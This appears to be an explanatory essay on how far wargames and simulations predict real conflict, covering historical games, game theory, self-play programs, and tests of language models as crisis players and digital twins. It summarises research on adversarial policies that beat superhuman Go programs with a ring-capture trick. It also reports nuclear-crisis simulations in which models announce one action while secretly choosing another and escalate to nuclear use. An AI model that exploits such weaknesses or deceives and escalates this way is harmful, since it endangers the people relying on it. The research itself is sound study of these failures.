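*Wargame Pathologies* (2019), from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), divides a wargame into ten elements, including the scenario, rules, players and analysis, any of which can go wrong. A game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, designed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is a good example of how these elements fit together.

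The designers begin with a scenario, which sets the date, the forces on each side and the events that led to war. CSIS set its Taiwan game in 2026. The players then split into teams and give orders for their own side. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks of simulated time. Real commanders see only the enemy forces that their scouts and satellites have found, so games usually hide the rest. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes separate maps for the American and Chinese views of the war.

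Umpires, who know where everything is, compare the orders after each turn, work out which forces meet, decide the results, and tell each team what it would have learned. They may rely on their own judgement, which wargamers call *free adjudication*, or follow written rules. CSIS based its rules partly on past campaigns and partly on estimates of how often each weapon hits.

Suppose four missiles are heading for a ship, each has a 40% chance of hitting, and one hit disables it. The ship escapes with probability $0.6^4$, or about 13%, and a dice roll decides whether it does. If the true chance of a hit is only 20%, the ship should escape 41% of the time. Players who keep losing ships because the game uses 40% will learn to be too cautious.

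Afterwards the teams meet to explain what they were trying to do and find out what the other side was hiding. Analysts then write up the lessons for the sponsor.

Wargames fail in three ways that people often confuse. The model of the weapons or the enemy may be wrong, so that players learn something false. This is the only one of the three that better data would fix. Leaders may also ignore a correct warning, or the organisers may alter the game to get the result they want.

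### American games about Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly fought Japan in wargames. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, later said that because of these games, nothing in the war surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) calls these games the breakout moment for wargaming.

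Many early games assumed that the American fleet would sail straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines. Players found that the fleet arrived in poor shape to fight and far from any repair yard. By the late 1930s the navy's plans had shifted towards a slower advance from island to island, which is roughly what happened in the war. The games probably contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much, because the same officers moved between the Naval War College and the planning staffs.

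Nimitz's exception, the kamikaze campaign, was a large one. In the seven months from February 1945, American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties as in any comparable earlier period, and U.S. Naval Institute (1946) attributes the overwhelming majority of the losses to kamikazes. His praise for the wargames was also too generous. At Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese ships sank four Allied cruisers in a night attack, using torpedoes with a much longer range than the Americans thought possible.

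The U.S. Navy had foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor, at least in outline. In four or more major fleet exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, American carriers launched mock attacks on the base and achieved surprise, according to a Navy history. The admirals in charge knew about the danger but not when an attack would come, and they lacked the equipment to guard against it every day. When Nimitz took over, he reviewed his predecessor's plan for defending ships in port against aircraft and left it unchanged.

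Officers who have wargamed a conflict in many different ways will recognise much of what happens in the real one. The games are useful preparation, but this recognition is weak evidence that games can predict, because nobody could have known beforehand which version to believe.

### The dice before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese commanders met on the battleship *Yamato* to play through their plan to seize Midway, an American-held atoll. They assumed that the American carriers would arrive only after the attack had begun. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

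The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* sank but reappeared in a game about the next operation. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two more carriers.

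U.S. Naval Institute (2002) calls the game "eerily prescient" and says umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* reports that the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did and that the umpire ruled it impossible.

The US Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) is more sceptical. It points out that in the real battle, bombers based on Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude and missed every time. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. If the total on the dice gave the number of hits, as the story implies, the rules could never have produced fewer than two hits. Ugaki was probably right to overrule them, and the game matched the real losses partly by accident.

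The story also depends on one witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group. No records of the game survive, and historians have found several errors in the book he published in 1951. He wrote, for example, that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the dive bombers arrived, but the Japanese aircraft were still in their hangars.

Fuchida's more serious charge was that every operation in the game, up to an assault on Hawaii, succeeded without the slightest difficulty, largely because Ugaki kept setting aside the umpires' rulings. If he remembered correctly, the game could not have tested the plan, even though the most famous ruling was sound.

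### Vietnam in the Pentagon basement

Leaders did not act on a warning from the Pentagon's SIGMA series, ten games played between 1962 and 1967. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether limited bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the communist rebels in the South. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a four-day game held that April with three teams of about 15 people, two moves and free adjudication.

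A second game, in September, tested the bombing theory again. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that a team headed by General Earle Wheeler played North Vietnam and answered the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

Much of what happened in the Vietnam wargames came true. In the games, US Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they really did. The games also anticipated that the US would eventually have more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam and face huge protests at home.

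Some of these matches are less impressive than they look. The players included people who would help make the real decisions, such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, so the American team was likely to act much as the government later did. The enemy's response was harder to foresee, and the games predicted it correctly. But Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, thinks that the umpires made a lucky guess about the rebels' determination, and that if people had played the game 20 or 200 more times, it might have ended very differently.

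Bundy thought the results too pessimistic. Others may have believed them but seen no better choice. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included the September game, admitted that his committee could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. The historian Mark Moyar argues that the president expected a long and bloody war but feared that withdrawal would lose much of East Asia. The later SIGMA games assumed that it would, instead of testing the idea. They also focused on gradual bombing, so they could not show whether the much heavier attacks the military chiefs wanted would have worked.

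The 1965 game came too late to matter. It began on 26 July, and two days later the president announced that he was sending more troops. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for several hours, but the officials gave them only 30 minutes.

### The fleet that sank and came back

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the clearest example of organisers altering a game. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, some at computers and some in live exercises. The US Joint Forces Command used it to test new methods of high-technology warfare in an imagined 2007 war against a country resembling Iraq or Iran. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, quotes the command's leader, General Buck Kernan, promising "free play" in which the enemy could win.

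Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy team. When he received an ultimatum his side could not accept, he struck first. He sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights, which gave the Americans little to intercept. His missiles and explosive-laden speedboats overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes.

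The organisers ruled that only four ships had sunk. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the government declassified in 2024, Van Riper says they reached that figure by working backwards from the number of ships the Americans needed to continue.

The simulation did contain an error in his favour, because American ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles and recalculated the losses, and the Americans lost just one ship fewer. This is a good way to check whether a result depends on a suspected flaw in the model. Other errors helped the Americans, who fired 67 more missile interceptors than they would really have had.

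From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The enemy team had to switch on its air defence radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them, and it could not fire on incoming troop transports. The Americans lacked the strength to take four defended islands, so the organisers had two of the islands surrender. The Americans also could not find the general whom Van Riper was playing, so the organisers gave them his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August, by which time Van Riper had already stepped down as commander.

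Refloating the ships was defensible. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to take part and had only a 36-hour window, and ending early would have wasted the rest of the exercise. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes Kernan's later explanation that the event was "first and foremost" an experiment. The restart also let the American team apply what it had learned from losing, just as resetting a flight simulator after a crash lets a pilot try again. The team repelled later attacks.

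The claims that followed are much harder to defend. Officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its main concepts, but Zenko found that the command had admitted in its own final report that scripting ensured an American victory. The victory was therefore not evidence that the concepts worked.

Van Riper's admirers overstate what his success proves. He already distrusted the new methods and set out to discredit them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq did not test his attack, because Iraq tried nothing similar against the fleet. The game exposed a weakness that deserved investigation, but it could not show how many ships a real attack would sink.

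### The drive to the Sea of Azov

American, British and Ukrainian officers played eight tabletop games before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. They concluded that, in the best case, Ukrainian troops could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off Russian forces in the south, according to The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*.

The attack began in early June. On the main front, troops were supposed to advance about 14 kilometres on the first day and reach the village of Robotyne. They took Robotyne in late August, and after nearly six months they had advanced about 19 kilometres.

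The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* describes what the planners got wrong. A captured Russian map showed more than 20,000 mines in an area about 6.5 kilometres square, or nearly 500 per square kilometre. In the first days the Ukrainians lost the use of about 60% of their mine-clearing equipment. About 70% of the soldiers in one leading brigade had never been in combat, and they were trying to use Western tactics without the air power those tactics normally require. Ukrainian officials also complained that the Americans did not understand how much drones had changed the fighting.

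The model looks wrong, but the offensive was not a clean test of the games. US commanders had wanted a single thrust in the south, starting in mid-April. Ukraine waited for more weapons and training, which gave the Russians longer to dig in, and then attacked in three places. The Americans could argue that nobody had carried out their plan, though the Ukrainians could reply that putting more troops in one place would have meant losing more vehicles in the same minefields.

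The headline figure was also only a best case, and a best case can be accurate even if it has a one in ten chance of happening. US intelligence agencies gave the offensive even odds of success, which was a more useful warning for anyone deciding whether to attack.

### What 24 invasions of Taiwan add

Schneider's objection to the SIGMA games, that one run proves little, applies to nearly all the games above. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, addressed this objection by running the CSIS invasion game 24 times. They began with a base scenario and then varied the assumptions to help or hinder the defenders. In one version, Taiwan fought alone.

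In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. China won when Taiwan had no help. A single game could not have separated the effect of American intervention from that of a lucky roll or an unusually good player. The repeated games also suggest that heavy losses do not depend on any one assumption, so planners can take that result more seriously than the outcome of a particular battle.

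CSIS later ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, including five in which the players were free to choose how far to escalate. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. Because this happened more than once, it is harder to attribute to one aggressive player.

The defenders won most of the 24 games, but that does not mean they would probably win a real war. The designers decided how often to play each scenario and could have made China the usual winner by playing "Taiwan alone" 20 more times. The games also share many rules, and repetition cannot correct a mistake in those rules.

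Other games have produced different winners. The US military keeps its games about China secret, but The Washington Times (2023) reports that, according to analysts and organisers, China often wins them. These results don't necessarily conflict with the published ones, because officers looking for weaknesses may deliberately start from harder assumptions. But the difference means that the published games are not a representative sample.

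### What a fair test would need

The famous historical games are an even worse sample, because people remember the ones that a disaster later seemed to confirm and mostly forget the ones that warned of a disaster that never came. Suppose officers have played 1,000 serious games about possible wars, and each has a 2% chance of closely resembling later events by luck. About 20 will look prophetic, and writers will retell those.

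An estimate that an army could reach the sea in 60 to 90 days is a prediction, even though the French armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook* (CICDE) and NATO's handbook both say that games are not meant to predict. Commanders who plan around such an estimate need to know how often estimates like it are right.

To find out, researchers would have to register every game before the event, including secret and boring ones, and write down what it implied, with probabilities attached. They could then score each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who gave Ukraine's offensive a 50% chance of success would score $(0.5 - 0)^2 = 0.25$, while somebody who gave it 80% would get a worse score of 0.64. Researchers would also need forecasts from similar experts who had read the same intelligence but not played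 the game, since otherwise the game might get credit for what its players already knew.

Such a test would need more cases than there are wars. If forecasts from games were right 70% of the time and those from experts without games 60%, researchers would need about 350 forecasts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could instead score smaller predictions within each game, such as whether the enemy strikes first or how quickly it moves its reserves, but predictions about the same war tend to be right or wrong together.

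After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, wargamers at RAND, an American research institute, informally compared the invasion with their earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. In Ukraine, Russian forces did not follow their own planning principles and were unprepared for strong resistance because they had expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. The wargamers had assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO. That assumption may still be correct, so we can't tell from the invasion of Ukraine whether the Baltic games were wrong.

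## Why is an adaptive opponent harder to simulate than a physical system?

An adaptive opponent is harder to simulate than a physical system because he may react to predictions about him. Calculating where a shell will land has no effect on the shell, but an enemy commander who suspects that planners expect him to defend one beach can respond by defending another, which makes the prediction wrong.

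### Matching pennies

The simplest example is a game called matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

The matcher can exploit any habit. If the other player shows heads 60% of the time, the matcher can always play heads and win 60% of the rounds. If the other player switches sides after 70% of rounds, the matcher can bet on a switch and win 70%. A better computer helps here, because it can find subtler habits.

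Now suppose the other player decides by tossing a fair coin. If the matcher plays heads with probability $q$, the matcher's chance of winning is

$$q \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The $q$ cancels out, so no amount of computing power can raise the matcher's winning rate above 50%. Even a perfect copy of the opponent wouldn't help, because the copy would toss its own coin. A spy who saw the real coin before the reveal would let the matcher win every round.

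Military choices are rarely so symmetrical. Suppose an attacker can land on a wide beach or a narrow one, and the defender has one reserve force to place. The attacker's chances of success are:

| | Reserve at wide beach | Reserve at narrow beach |
|---|---|---|
| Land at wide beach | 30% | 90% |
| Land at narrow beach | 60% | 20% |

The attacker's safest policy is to choose at random, landing at the wide beach with probability 40%. The chance of success is then 48% wherever the reserve is, since 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 both equal 48. A defender with an excellent simulator could work out that figure but not which beach the attacker will choose. The simulator would still be useful, because it could show that always guarding the wide beach gives a 60% chance of success to an attacker who notices the pattern, while guarding it at random 70% of the time holds the attacker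 to 48%.

Generals seldom make decisions at random, and people are bad at being random, so a real enemy usually has habits that a model could find. But the model needs many rounds to learn those habits, and an invasion has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### What planners don't know about an opponent

In matching pennies, both players know the rules, the options and what the other player wants. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains that foreign policy is harder to model because governments keep some of their preferences private and misrepresent others on purpose. They also rarely pursue a single goal, and may care about security, trade, legitimacy and staying in office all at once. Planners who think an enemy is fighting for territory will expect him to stop when his losses exceed what the territory is worth, but he may never stop if he is really fighting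 to stay in power.

An opponent's private information can matter as much as his goals, as it did with the hidden guns at Dieppe. A model may also omit some of his options. A model of an enemy's radio network, for example, would have missed the couriers in Millennium Challenge 2002. Pozniak and Sania contrast real diplomacy with the board game *Diplomacy*, whose rules define every legal move. Real governments can invent new moves and even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules.

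An opponent who knows that someone is modelling him can also feed the model false data. Before D-Day, the Allies used dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic to suggest that an army was preparing to cross to Calais, where many German commanders already expected the invasion. Better analysis of that traffic could have made the Germans more confident that the invasion would come at Calais.

### Why self-play works in Go and poker

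Computers nevertheless beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, all of which have adaptive opponents. Most of the programs learned largely by *self-play*, as AlphaZero did with chess, adjusting their strategy after games against copies of themselves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says this method is fast because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the difficulty rises at about the right rate. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, took days to reach a level that takes people years, if they get there at all.

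Hidden information makes self-play harder but doesn't prevent it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the enemy's forces. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports the first superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a short version of a board wargame in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game at a superhuman level on an ordinary computer.

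In all these games the rules are exact, so the simulator reproduces the game perfectly. The score shows clearly who won. Practice is also extremely fast, and the simulator Straka and colleagues built can run more than 40 million frames of play per second.

These programs also don't have to predict the particular person they are playing. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, that strategy is to toss a fair coin, which only breaks even. In poker, such a strategy does much better against people, because they make mistakes that lose them money. Self-play can come close to such a strategy without any information about human opponents.

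This shortcut doesn't work for war. Two nuclear powers in a crisis are rivals, but both would lose from a nuclear war, so how far one can safely push depends on what the other will tolerate. The same strategy might make one leader back down and another attack. Playing copies of one program against each other can't show which kind of leader the real opponent is.

### How odd strategies beat superhuman Go programs

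Self-play can leave large gaps in a program's skill, even in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. The attacker plays badly in other respects, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

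Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Studying the trick.** KataGo's developer added positions showing the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought the attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. A retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo took 65,536 search steps before each move, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games against a program searching less deeply.
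- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
- **A different design.** They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, and the ring attack beat that too.

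Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents with its own habits gains little from exploring unusual positions. Wargamers face the same risk when they recruit the enemy team from their own staff college. The arms race also shows that an organisation can fix every weakness its opponents have found so far and still be nearly as easy for a new opponent to beat.

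However, the attackers could practise as often as they liked against an exact copy of an opponent that never changed, which made simulation a very good substitute for trial and error. Military planners have no such copy of an enemy leader, and the nearest thing anyone has proposed is a language model told to act like one.

### Language models as wargame players

In an early test of language models as stand-ins for human wargame players, the more capable models were no more accurate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the 21 about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and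 GPT-4o on 9.

The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing the players as all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. This is a serious fault in a simulated opponent, since planners want to know how a particular leader differs from the average one.

More recent models have done little better at matching people in crisis games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions, but only 16–33% of the 45 second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random picks would have matched 17–33% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair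 to the models, because nobody measured how often two groups of students would have agreed.

The answers also depend on which model planners use, and often on chance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, in thousands of variations, and asked each question five times. In scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one Chinese model, ERNIE, to 23% for another, GLM. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. A real leader might also decide differently on another day, but nobody knows whether the models vary in the same way, so planners can't treat four nuclear threats in five runs as an 80% chance of a threat.

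Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how well models predict an opponent that is also trying to predict them. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

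In games without a deadline, the forecasts were fairly good. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 was restrained in these games and lost all four it played against other models. When a scenario had a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

An opponent's reputation is useful evidence until the opponent has a reason to exploit it, and forecasts based on earlier restraint can then fail badly. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. A random accident built into the game then turned that campaign into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf"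 might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

Payne's games had no human players, so they show how models play against one another, not how leaders behave. The models seem to behave differently from leaders. Each used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games, though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. None ever chose any of the eight concessions available, whereas the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne's scenarios may have been harsher than most real crises, but a simulated enemy that never concedes would be a poor guide to when a real enemy might.

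### Predicting crowds

Language models are much better at predicting how large groups of people will respond. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, researchers collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. Its predictions of 469 effects were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, although it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, out of a maximum of 1.

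The newest test used results that the models could not have seen in training. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If the outcome were men's height, that would be about four millimetres. Guessing the average effect from the other papers was already quite accurate, with a median error of 0.082, but the model did clearly better.

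Models can also predict how groups differ. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

A simulated crowd can have the right averages without containing realistic people. A model might correctly predict how many Americans attend church and how many want stricter gun laws, but be wrong about how many do both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from each of two large American surveys. They compared how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated person with how far they were from the most similar other real person. All six models in their main test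 left some real people without a close match, and the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer independently from the real totals. Stronger models and longer prompts helped, but none did as well as a standard statistical model. That model had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers, which planners who need a simulation usually lack.

### Predicting one person

A crowd is easier to predict than one person because individual surprises mostly cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of agreeing to something, independently of the others. The share who agree will almost certainly be between 55% and 65%. But if only one person's answer matters, the best forecast is that they will agree, and it will be wrong 40% of the time.

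The obvious remedy is to learn more about that person. Researchers have tried this by building *digital twins*, language models given detailed information about real individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study since updated with the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. The twins gave the same answers as the real people to 72.8% of the questions in a long-running social survey. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The twins therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over always choosing the most common answer, which would have scored 59.3%.

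The twins did worse when money was at stake. Participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the two hours of interviews had not improved the predictions. The twins' choices were closer to the most profitable ones than the participants' choices were. Of all these tests, the games are the most like a crisis, because people's choices had consequences for themselves and others.

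Other tests found that simulations predicted individuals less well, even in surveys. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.20. On an accuracy measure where random answers scored 63%, the twins scored 74.8%, and models given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored 74.6%. Park and colleagues used a newer model and an established survey instead of unfamiliar studies, which probably explains part of the difference. Predicting an enemy leader in a crisis is more like predicting answers in the unfamiliar studies.

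A low average error can therefore be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models used people's writing to predict their answers to personality questionnaires. The errors were often small because in many cases the models were predicting a typical person, and most people are fairly typical. Planners most need to know when a leader will do something unusual.

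Political leaders leave more evidence than most people, but a decision to go to war is harder to predict from it than a routine vote. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used models to predict individual members' votes from brief descriptions and scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Members vote in public hundreds of times a year, usually with their party group. A leader may decide whether to go to war only once in a lifetime, with no party colleagues to copy and good reason to hide the decision.

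Errors also accumulate when events depend on a series of choices. A model that correctly predicted 80% of a leader's decisions would get five in a row right only 33% of the time, if its errors were independent. It could still help planners prepare for the few most likely sequences.

Unlike the survey respondents, an enemy leader would gain something by proving their twin wrong. If planners rely on a publicly available model, the leader's staff can ask it the same question, see what the planners expect, and recommend something else.

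## Does behaviour learned in a simulator survive in the real world?

Robotics has an advantage over wargaming because physical objects, such as a table or a metal bracket, will not change to defeat a prediction, as an enemy leader might. Engineers can also run the same behaviour many times in a simulator and on a real machine, and measure how much worse it does on the machine.

Robots learn much of this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually adjusts its actions to increase the reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what the robot senses. A robot learning to walk this way may fall many thousands of times. Simulated falls damage no hardware, and modern graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once.

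The method often works. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, report that simulated practice has taught four-legged robots to cross difficult ground and helped drones to beat human champions at racing. But most policies lose something on the way. If $J$ is a policy's average score, its sim-to-real gap is

$$G = |J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|.$$

A policy that picks up 95% of cups in the simulator and 70% on a real table has a gap of 25 percentage points. The simulator can be inaccurate without causing a large gap if its inaccuracies don't affect whether the policy works.

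### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap to many separate mismatches, including these:

| Source | In a typical simulator | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Parts are rigid and friction is simple | Parts bend, objects slip, batteries weaken under load |
| Sensing | Images are clean and errors purely random | Lenses flare, and errors depend on heat, light and movement |
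| Control delays | Motors obey at once | Motors lag, and built-in filters alter the commands |
| Starting conditions | Objects start in exact positions | Objects start in positions that the policy never met in training |
| Measure of success | The score uses exact knowledge of every collision | The robot's sensors miss some collisions |

Some differences between a simulator and a real robot are easy to correct once noticed. Others are hard to find because manufacturers often restrict access to the software inside their motors. The effect of the battery is particularly easy to miss in gentle tests. Battery voltage drops when the motors draw the most power, so a robot may walk normally for weeks and then lack the strength for its first big jump.

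More realistic physics does not help if the measure of success is wrong. For example, if a simulator counts a cup as delivered when it is within a centimetre of the target, even lying on its side, a policy can score 100% while spilling every drink.

### How small errors build up

Each step of a plan starts where the last one ended, so an early error affects every later step. The standard theorem about this is the *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh.

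Suppose a robot can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts for slightly less than the one before it, by a factor $\gamma$. The most it can earn in total is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also roughly how many steps ahead the planner is looking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this horizon is 100 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for a fixed policy as

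$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \epsilon_R H + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T H^2}{2}.$$

Here $V$ is the long-run reward and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for one step. The term $\epsilon_T$ measures how wrong the simulator can be about what happens next. It is the sum of the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states.

The horizon is squared in the second term because the simulator can go wrong at any of about $H$ steps, and each mistake can affect the rewards of about $H$ later ones. If the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcome at every step, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02, since that 1% is missing from one outcome and added to another. With a horizon of 100 steps and no error in the rewards, the simulator's estimate of the total reward could be off by up to 0.99 × 0.02 × 100² / 2 = 99, out of a possible 100.

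Lobel and Parr showed that the real worst case is less bad, because the lemma counts some of the same probability as going astray again and again. They derived the smallest limit that always holds. With no error in the rewards, it is

$$H - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

| Misplaced probability per step | Horizon (steps) | Highest possible reward | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
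|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

Small errors in a simulator are most dangerous when the real failures are irreversible. For example, a simulator might leave out a hole in the floor. At each step the robot has a 1% chance of falling in, and it can never climb out. The simulator predicts a total reward of 100, but the robot earns about 50 on average. If it could climb out after a step or two, it would lose very little.

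Many unrepeatable decisions have only one result that matters, such as whether a spacecraft lands. For these decisions, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a milder limit, with the error in the predicted chance of success growing at most in proportion to the number of steps. If a simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each of 20 steps, the prediction could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. The paper also considers a model that predicts the final score directly, without simulating the steps, so errors can't build up from one step to the next. But training that model requires the results of many similar attempts, which planners facing a first attempt don't have.

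All these figures are upper limits, and a real policy usually does better. A walking robot that drifts left, for example, can detect the drift and steer back.

### Choosing the plan that the simulator overrates

The simulation lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance. Planners more often search the simulator for the policy with the highest score, and that score is likely to be higher than the policy deserves. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In the earlier example about Goodhart's law, it made the best of 1,000 equally good plans look 32 points better than it was.

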